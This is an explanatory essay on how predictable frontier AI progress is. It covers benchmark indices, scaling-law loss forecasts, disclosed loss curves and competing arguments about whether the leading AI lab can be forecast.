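# How predictable AI progress is, and what that means for forecasting which company will lead

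## What is being predicted, and the argument that it cannot be

Forecasting AI progress means predicting how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and who will build them. Investors, governments and firms that buy AI services make such forecasts, if only implicitly, when they sign a contract. Most interest is in a small group of companies that train large AI models, known in the field as labs, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The frontier at a given date is the best model that any lab has made publicly available.

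Researchers who plot frontier AI capability over time find a nearly straight line. But journalists describe turmoil among the companies, as in Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), which described an industry whose leaders rise and fall every few months. Whether both can be true, and what anyone could then know about next year's leader, depends first on exactly what the forecaster is trying to predict.

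### How labs build and measure a model

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides a model's development into stages. Staff first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its errors. With text, the network predicts the next piece, and the loss measures how bad its predictions are, so lower is better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

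Post-training makes this raw predictor useful. Engineers train it further on examples from a particular field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Labs rely heavily on this stage to make reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied, and then decide whether to release the model. According to the same assessment, most gains before January 2025 came from larger models and more pre-training, but since then they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

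The tests are mostly benchmarks. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, defines a benchmark as a standard suite of curated data, specific tasks and a measure of success fixed beforehand. Nguyen also lists ways a score can mislead. The questions may have been in the model's training data. A lab that targets a score can raise it without improving the underlying ability. Small changes in the choice of tasks can reorder the ranking, which makes it harder to say which company leads. A benchmark also stops distinguishing the leading models once they all score near 100%.

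The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round the short life of individual benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who stitched 38 benchmarks together using the results of 179 models. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken tests B and C. Their results on B give a common point of comparison, and with enough such overlaps a statistical fit can place every model and every test on one scale. The fit rests on this formula:

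expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty in the same units, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The method uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, compute or the developer's identity, so if capability rises in a straight line over time, that is not because the method assumes it.

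The formula does not determine the scale. Anyone could add ten to every capability and every difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, and each predicted score would stay the same. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 means only that a model is halfway between those two.

Epoch AI reports an average estimate of capability and a 90% credible interval for every model except the anchors, whose values are set by definition. The intervals therefore describe each model's position relative to the anchors. Given the benchmark scores and the assumptions of the fit, there is a 90% probability that a model's capability lies inside its interval. If the intervals of two rival models overlap heavily, the scores may not be enough to tell which is better.

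The intervals leave out some sources of uncertainty. They are calculated as if one number could describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is false. Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The intervals also don't account for labs training towards the benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that ECI points resemble IQ points, where modelling assumptions fix the size of each step, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. This matters much more for measuring the pace of progress, which depends on the size of the steps, than for saying who is ahead, which depends only on the order of the scores.

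### Four targets

The narrowest forecast is of a planned model's loss. The lab chooses the model's size, data and compute, and wants to know the loss before paying for the training run. To estimate it, labs use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss or performance to those quantities. Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few theories in deep learning that extrapolate far. But few people outside a lab care about loss itself, and researchers have tended to regard predictions of performance on actual tasks as unreliable by comparison. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues dispute that view in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025).

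Forecasting the pace of the frontier is different. It means predicting how capable the best public model will be at some future date, whoever makes it. Forecasters can get this right without knowing how the improvement will come about.

Extending a trend line works less well for predicting when a particular ability or method will arrive than for predicting overall capability. Ho and colleagues found that extending the capability trend in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have produced a forecast only slightly too low over the following year. But every model that advanced the frontier after that point was a reasoning model, and a forecaster could not have predicted that from the trend line.

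The last thing being predicted is which lab will lead. In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, the forecasting firm FutureSearch asked which lab would be ahead at the end of 2026, judged by the quality of its AI systems and not by business results. Axios moved between benchmark rankings, enterprise revenue, consumer market share and control of "the AI narrative". A lab can lead on one of these measures and trail on another, so nobody can score a forecast of "the leader" until the forecaster says which measure they mean.

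### Predictability as the size of the error

Asking whether any of these targets "is predictable" invites a yes or a no, and neither is much use. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked instead how wrong a simple forecast tends to be at each distance into the future. They took cost records for 53 technologies, placed themselves at past dates, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

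y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the steady yearly trend and n is a random shock. Shocks accumulate because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a forecaster extends the estimated trend τ years ahead, the error therefore comes from both the τ years of new shocks and the error in the estimate of μ, which has a larger effect the further ahead one looks. If the shocks are independent, with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is K²(τ + τ²/m). With ten past yearly changes, the typical error ten years out is about four times the typical error one year out.

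Such a forecast can still be useful. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Trends in their data sometimes broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

The same arithmetic suggests how progress could be regular while the leader remains uncertain. If two labs improve along a common trend, each with its own shocks, the trend cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, leaving today's gap plus the net effect of both labs' accumulated shocks. An error that is small relative to a year of general progress may therefore be larger than the gap between the labs. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other, on a scale where the frontier was gaining about 0.55 units a year, so less than five months of progress separated them. An error of 0.1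 units would be acceptable in a forecast of the frontier, but it might be enough to make a forecast of the leader name the wrong company.

### Chance, and what outsiders do not know

A surprise can come from chance in the research, when even the people running an experiment don't know how it will turn out. It can also come from an outsider not knowing something a lab already knows. The two look alike to outsiders, but better information can reduce only the second kind of surprise.

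Outsiders' uncertainty about computing capacity is a clear case of ignorance rather than chance, since each company could count its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much capacity each lab was using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The median estimate is 1.74 million for OpenAI (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (1.01 to 2.55 million), so outsiders cannot say with confidence which of the two had more.

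Much the same holds for unreleased models and unpublished ideas. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model that the public could not use reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about the systems that companies use only internally. In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now has his own lab, Safe Superintelligence, how models might learn as efficiently as people do. Sutskever said that he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

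Forecasters inside a company can also be far off, even with its private figures. According to Axios, Anthropic reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early, while OpenAI missed internal targets.

### The sceptical argument

The case against forecasting the leader runs as follows.

1. Labs find new methods by experiment, with little theory to say in advance what will work.
2. Large gains come from breakthroughs that nobody can schedule.
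3. Any lab may make the next breakthrough.
4. No advantage that a lab holds today reliably outweighs such a breakthrough.

Therefore, forecasts of which lab will lead deserve little confidence.

Researchers' own accounts of their work support premise 1. Nguyen describes modern AI as progressing largely through repeated trials and "alchemical" experimentation. Researchers start from a setup that works and explore from there, and they seldom derive a prediction and then test it. Even choosing routine settings, such as the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights, often takes long searches, manual tuning and expert intuition.

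Sutskever's contrast between spending on scale and spending on research is relevant to premise 2. He told Patel that a company enlarging a known recipe knows it will get something for its investment, while a company paying for research can only send its researchers off to come up with something. He called roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and argued that the age of research had returned because another hundredfold increase in scale would not by itself transform everything.

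Sutskever also gave historical examples to support premise 3. AlexNet, the network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The original experiments on the transformer, the design that underlies most current models, used no more than 64 chips from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. If ideas that important need so little hardware, a small lab can find one. Sutskever runs a small lab, so he has an interest in this being true. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) extended the argument to companies that don't exist yet. Google, which eventually won the web browser market, did not exist in 1996 or 1997, when technology executives already saw the browser as a prize.

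The argument depends on premise 4 more than it may seem to. Without it, a large lab could miss the next breakthrough, copy it within weeks, apply it with far more chips and stay in front. Sceptics point to how quickly strong positions have eroded. According to Axios, OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, but Anthropic had passed it in enterprise revenue by the next spring. Several business customers told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch.

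Under this argument, a forecaster can still consider one lab the most likely to lead, but should not give it a high probability.

### The opposing argument

The reply is shorter.

1. Compute drives capability at the frontier.
2. Forecasters can predict how much compute each lab will have.

Therefore, forecasters can predict which lab will lead.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the main statistical support for premise 1 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. They concluded that no company is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals. The forecaster also needs the converse, that the lab with the most compute will usually have the best model.

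Premise 2 draws on the fact that companies plan ahead for the money, electricity and buildings that computing capacity requires. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports an internal OpenAI forecast that its data-centre capacity will reach at least ten gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent the year before. Outsiders also publish projections. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the two or three largest AI companies would raise their share of the world's AI compute from 5–10% to 15–20% by the end of 2027. But to predict which company will lead, a forecaster has to get the labs' relative shares right, not just the total.

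People who accept this argument tend to be pessimistic about new companies. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* examines six young research companies, including Safe Superintelligence, and judges that three are not on course to reach the frontier until the mid to late 2030s. It questions how startups can hope to compete if even Google, Meta and xAI struggle to keep up.

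The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Sutskever conceded to Patel that compute becomes one of the big differentiators when every lab works within the same paradigm. He also agreed that the transformer won general acceptance only after people had tested it with more and more compute. The camps disagree about how often a new method changes which labs lead, and whether the labs with the most chips can adopt it before its inventor gets too far ahead.

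## What scaling laws predict about a model before it is trained

Scaling laws provide a mathematical basis for Sutskever's remark that a company knows it will get something for its investment when it enlarges a known recipe. Their forecasts of a model's loss are sometimes very accurate, but estimating what the model will be able to do is much harder.

### How engineers measure loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a model's loss. An engineer gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the engineer takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results to get the loss. A model that always gave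 the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

### The formula and a worked forecast

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell along a power law as they increased model size, data or compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, which is about 11% for their exponent of 0.05.

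Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, produced the version that most later work starts from. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another name for weights), and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

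E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, as nobody can be certain which word follows "I really like". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and a tenfold increase in parameters (N) divides it by about 2.2. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, and a tenfold increase in tokens (D) divides it by about 1.9. Because the terms are added together, making the model bigger doesn't reduce the loss from limited data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 6ND in total, so a lab with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less data.

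Suppose a lab wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. It first trains three smaller models, each with the same 20 tokens per parameter. If the formula held exactly, the lab would see the losses in the first three rows below.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 3.49 |
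| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 |

The lab sees only the total losses in the small runs. Loss falls by 0.91 from the first run to the second and by 0.45 from the second to the third, so each hundredfold increase in compute lowers it about half as much as the one before. If that pattern continues, the next increase will lower the loss by about 0.22, to 1.91, which matches the formula's value for the large run.

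Real runs are noisier, and the floor E is hard to estimate because no model gets close to it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the DeepMind data from the published plots and estimated E at about 1.82. Their version of the formula gives 1.96 for the large run, which differs from the original formula's prediction by a fifth of the improvement expected from the last hundredfold increase in compute.

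The two original papers also gave different advice on how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to a badly chosen setting in Kaplan's small runs, which reduced the size of the training steps on the same schedule however long the run was. This skewed Kaplan's scaling law toward models that were too large. DeepMind then tested the advice of Hoffmann's team by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about as much compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most benchmarks.

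### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in its training data. To do this, it fitted a power law in compute, plus a constant floor, to the losses of small models trained with the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from the run, and the prediction closely matched the final loss.

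OpenAI then published very little about its models' losses for more than three years. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures for every generation since GPT-3.5, hoping that labs would use them to set shared safety limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict (or equivalently to compress) a very large dataset. On this view, loss is the best single measure of how much intelligence the other techniques can harness.

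Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, read the values off the chart. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and 0.91 for GPT-4, then barely moved until the end of 2025. In 2026 it fell from about 0.87 for GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model reached about 0.73. Raschka's calculation converts these losses into the typical probability given to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean), which rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

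OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of three years, even though its models improved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) concluded that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A forecast that extended the flat stretch of the curve into 2026 would have missed a fall in loss that Parekh put at about five times that of the previous three years combined.

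Scaling laws relate loss to compute and data, not to the date, so this does not refute them. Raschka said he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in 2026 came from larger runs and how much from a better training recipe.

Pachocki also acknowledged, in Parekh's summary, that new abilities appeared as loss fell but nobody knew in advance when they would. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 was the first to benefit much from thinking before it answered. Useful coding, expertise in cybersecurity and breakthrough mathematics came later. Pachocki expects more abilities at a loss of around 0.7 but cannot name them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by thezvi, said nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

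Pachocki also conceded that loss does not correspond to performance on any particular task, that it misses the gains from reasoning, and that nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI measured the curve on only a small sample of code, and some readers worried that the company had not corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from how it was measured, which thezvi thought possible but unlikely.

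### From loss to ability

Even if a lab knew its next model's loss exactly, it would still have to work out how well the model would score on a given test, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Loss can fall because the model has become better at predicting routine phrases, which may do little for its mathematics.

Many tasks also have a threshold, because one mistake spoils the result. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the job 13% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A forecast of per-step accuracy that is off by one percentage point can therefore put the predicted success rate for the whole job off by a factor of almost three.

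The way a benchmark is scored adds more uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 40%. It earns the mark if the other three options have 20% each, but loses it if one of them has 45%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so to forecast the score, the lab also needs to know how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

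Post-training can change a model's abilities greatly while leaving the pre-training loss where it was. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki with his own company's figures. Loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, wrote Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, lists these examples, scored on Anthropic's own capability index:

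| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but their scores differed by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 clearly had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points lower than o3, a reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

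In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast this kind of improvement happens. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted the reasoning models' ECI scores to that loss and the release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain did not show up in the loss. The result hardly changed whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material, which makes OpenAI's choice of code look less worrying. The sample is small, though, and Ivanov was unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

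A correct loss forecast can still be misleading if the lab changes its training recipe between the runs used to fit the forecast and the model it releases.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on sums with a few digits over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

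Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump came from how the tests were scored. The arithmetic tests gave credit only if every digit was right. When they scored GPT-3's answers by the number of changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. They also examined the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise. They even made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

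They were right about the shape of many of these curves, and a lab can use their reply to look for progress on a task before its models ever complete it. The reply is less useful for predicting dates. A nearly correct program doesn't help someone who needs it to run, so the strict metric is often the one that matters. To predict when models will pass it, a forecaster has to find a more lenient measure that improves smoothly and know how scores on that measure translate into success. Researchers have mostly worked this out only afterwards. OpenAI had tracked a smooth quantity since GPT-3.5 and still could not say when the abilities on Pachocki's list would arrive.

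According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI's researchers successfully predicted the share of problems GPT-4 would solve on a subset of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The same approach would have failed on another task, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on that task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

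### Tests of benchmark forecasts

Since then, researchers have tested such forecasts on many more tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data to see whether losses at small scale predicted task performance at larger scale. A simple scaling law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes, such as measuring loss on different text, could alter the trend completely.

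Krajewski and colleagues had much better results when they fitted benchmark accuracy directly to compute. As long as they kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss worked less well, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. Krajewski's team trained its own models and controlled the recipe, while Lourie's team analysed experiments that others had set up in various ways, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

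*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a model can score after post-training, given the compute used to pre-train it. The study used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones, covering six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, placed so that 98% of models should fall below it. The curve therefore estimates the score that a very good post-training effort can achieve. At 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute, the estimates were 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard competition mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

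They then fitted the curves to open-weight models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, as newer models kept scoring above the old curve at the same compute. The scores of raw pre-trained models tracked compute less closely, and larger models sometimes scored below smaller ones, so compute predicted the performance a model could reach after post-training better than its performance before.

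The test was easier than it may sound, because most of the periods lasted only three months and Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only within the range of compute that both periods covered. It therefore provides little evidence about models larger than any in the data. A baseline that ignored compute missed its target by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. A limit that 2% of models should exceed also does not predict any particular model's performance, since a model may fall well short of it.

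In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor of downstream performance than loss on general text. They measured how well each model predicted each token of a worked solution written by an expert (in most tests, a stronger AI model). A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the preceding ones. They calculated 80 such measures, for example how often the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model was unsure.

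They tried this on 18 reasoning models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, choosing the combination of measures on four benchmarks and testing it on two others. They scored each ranking by its correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Loss on web text scored 0.36, the best single measure averaged 0.54, and a weighted combination scored 0.81. In a separate experiment, the team also used the measures to extrapolate accuracy from early in a training run to a point with 18 times more compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

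Much of the difficulty in predicting ability therefore comes from using the wrong measure, so researchers can reduce it by choosing a better one. But a factor of 18 is small compared with the factor of 10,000 over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. The method also needs a model that already exists, at least in part, and access to the probabilities it assigns to each token. Usually only the lab developing the model has either.

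### Who can use a scaling law

A scaling law holds for a particular recipe, meaning the data, network design, training settings and post-training. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss because it trained its small models with the same method as GPT-4. A lab's engineers can hold the recipe fixed, train small versions of a planned model, and refit the scaling law whenever they change the recipe.

Outsiders often don't even know how much compute a model used. Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author in 2020 and now chief architect at Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much his company uses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, he said most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. An analyst who put too high a compute figure into an otherwise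 correct formula would have predicted too low a loss.

Readers can't tell from published losses which lab is ahead either. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves but not their levels, as oaoage reports from Kaplan's reply. Even on a common test, the model with the lower loss might not be the more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable.

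A lab's forecasting advantage is also limited to training methods it has already tried. Once its researchers have a promising method, they can use small runs to judge whether a larger one is worth the money. But nobody, including OpenAI, could have used a curve fitted to the old method to predict how much reasoning training would add or which lab would develop it first.

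## How steadily the best available model improves

The simplest way to forecast how quickly the best available model will improve is to extend the trend in past results, including gains from new methods. How well this works depends on how far past results have departed from the trend and whether those departures fade or last.

### Whether surprises last

The simplest model of progress is a fixed line with some scatter around it:

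y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here y(t) is the level reached in year t, μ is the yearly trend and e(t) is a one-off error. After an unusually good year, progress returns to the trend line. In the random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond preferred, every shock permanently changes the level. If the shocks are independent, their combined effect is typically twice as large after four years as after one.

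To test this, Farmer and Lafond started from 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, from transistors to polystyrene. They estimated each trend from five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the random walk predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. When they added one parameter for this correlation, fitted to the errors themselves, the predicted errors matched the observed ones. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias.

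The test made trend-following easier than it would be in practice, because Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last. Farmer and Lafond also measured costs, while the ECI measures performance.

### The ECI since 2024

Epoch AI fits its trend lines through the models that set a new ECI record when they came out. In its data of 1 September 2026, the line through ten models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. The line through thirteen reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year.

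The reasoning models lie close to their line, at a typical distance of about 1.1 points, or one month of progress. GPT-5 Pro was the furthest away, 2.2 points below the line in October 2025. Some of this scatter may be measurement error, since the 90% interval for Fable 5 is more than six points wide.

A line through record-setting models makes progress look steadier than it was because it leaves out the time between records. The table uses the same data but lists the best model publicly available at three-month intervals.

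| Date | Best public model | ECI | Gain since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | – |
| 12 December 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 0.0 |
| 12 March 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| 12 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| 12 September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| 12 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 3.5 |
| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 3.9 |

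The average gain is 3.7 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 2.0. If the frontier follows a random walk with those values, a forecast will typically be off by 2.1 points after one quarter and by 5.0 points, or about four months of progress, after a year. If the shocks are as strongly correlated as Farmer and Lafond found for other technologies, the error after a year is about seven points, or nearly six months of progress.

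Seven changes are very few to estimate this from, and the estimate depends on the dates chosen. OpenAI released o1 five days after the second date, so moving all the dates a week later would shift o1's six-point gain into the first quarter.

Even so, the frontier looks steady compared with other technologies. The quarterly shocks add up to about 4 points over a year, roughly a quarter of the yearly trend. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the yearly shock was about half the trend for transistors and averaged more than three quarters of the trend across technologies. This ratio doesn't depend on the ECI's units, since rescaling the index would change the shocks and the trend by the same factor. The comparison favours AI in one respect, because the ECI combines many benchmarks and so smooths out the peculiarities of each.

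### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low a year later. The forecast is much worse with the later ECI data. A least-squares line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches about 132 in September 2025, when the best model, GPT-5, was at 150.

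The line is so flat because GPT-4 was far ahead of everything else in March 2023, and no model in the data beat it for almost a year. Adding one earlier model halves the forecast's error. Meta's LLaMA-65B came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 110, against GPT-4's 126. With LLaMA-65B in the fit, the line rises by 9.3 points a year and reaches 141, which is still nine points too low.

GPT-4 is a good starting point because Epoch AI judges it to be the first genuinely frontier model in its standard data. Ho and colleagues used an earlier version of the scale, and a different choice of models and starting date may explain why their forecast did so much better. The old trend falls short even with hindsight, since Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning training, fitted to releases up to February 2025, reaches only about 139 by September 2025.

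So the regularity since late 2024 is real, but nothing in the earlier scores indicated that the pace was about to double.

### A forecast for November 2026

The trend since then can be tested on newer models. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June 2026. At 14 points a year from there, the frontier should have reached about 169 by mid-November. Epoch AI's trend line gives 168, because Fable 5 scored half a point above the line. The 90% prediction interval runs from about 164.5 to 174. Treating the quarterly gains as a random walk gives nearly the same range, 163 to 174.

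Anyone checking the forecast has to check that the scale hasn't changed, and it seems to have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data of 1 September, but 162 when Lee compared it with newer models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 166 on 23 October. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI re-estimated the index as new benchmark results came in. Only the two anchors, at 130 and 150, have fixed scores. Both are now well below the frontier, so re-estimating the index can stretch the top of the scale even if no model has changed.

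With that caveat, the forecast did well at first. In the data of 1 September, no model had beaten Fable 5 over the summer, so the frontier was about 2.5 points below the line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in Lee's analysis, which is within 1.5 points of the line at any date in September or October.

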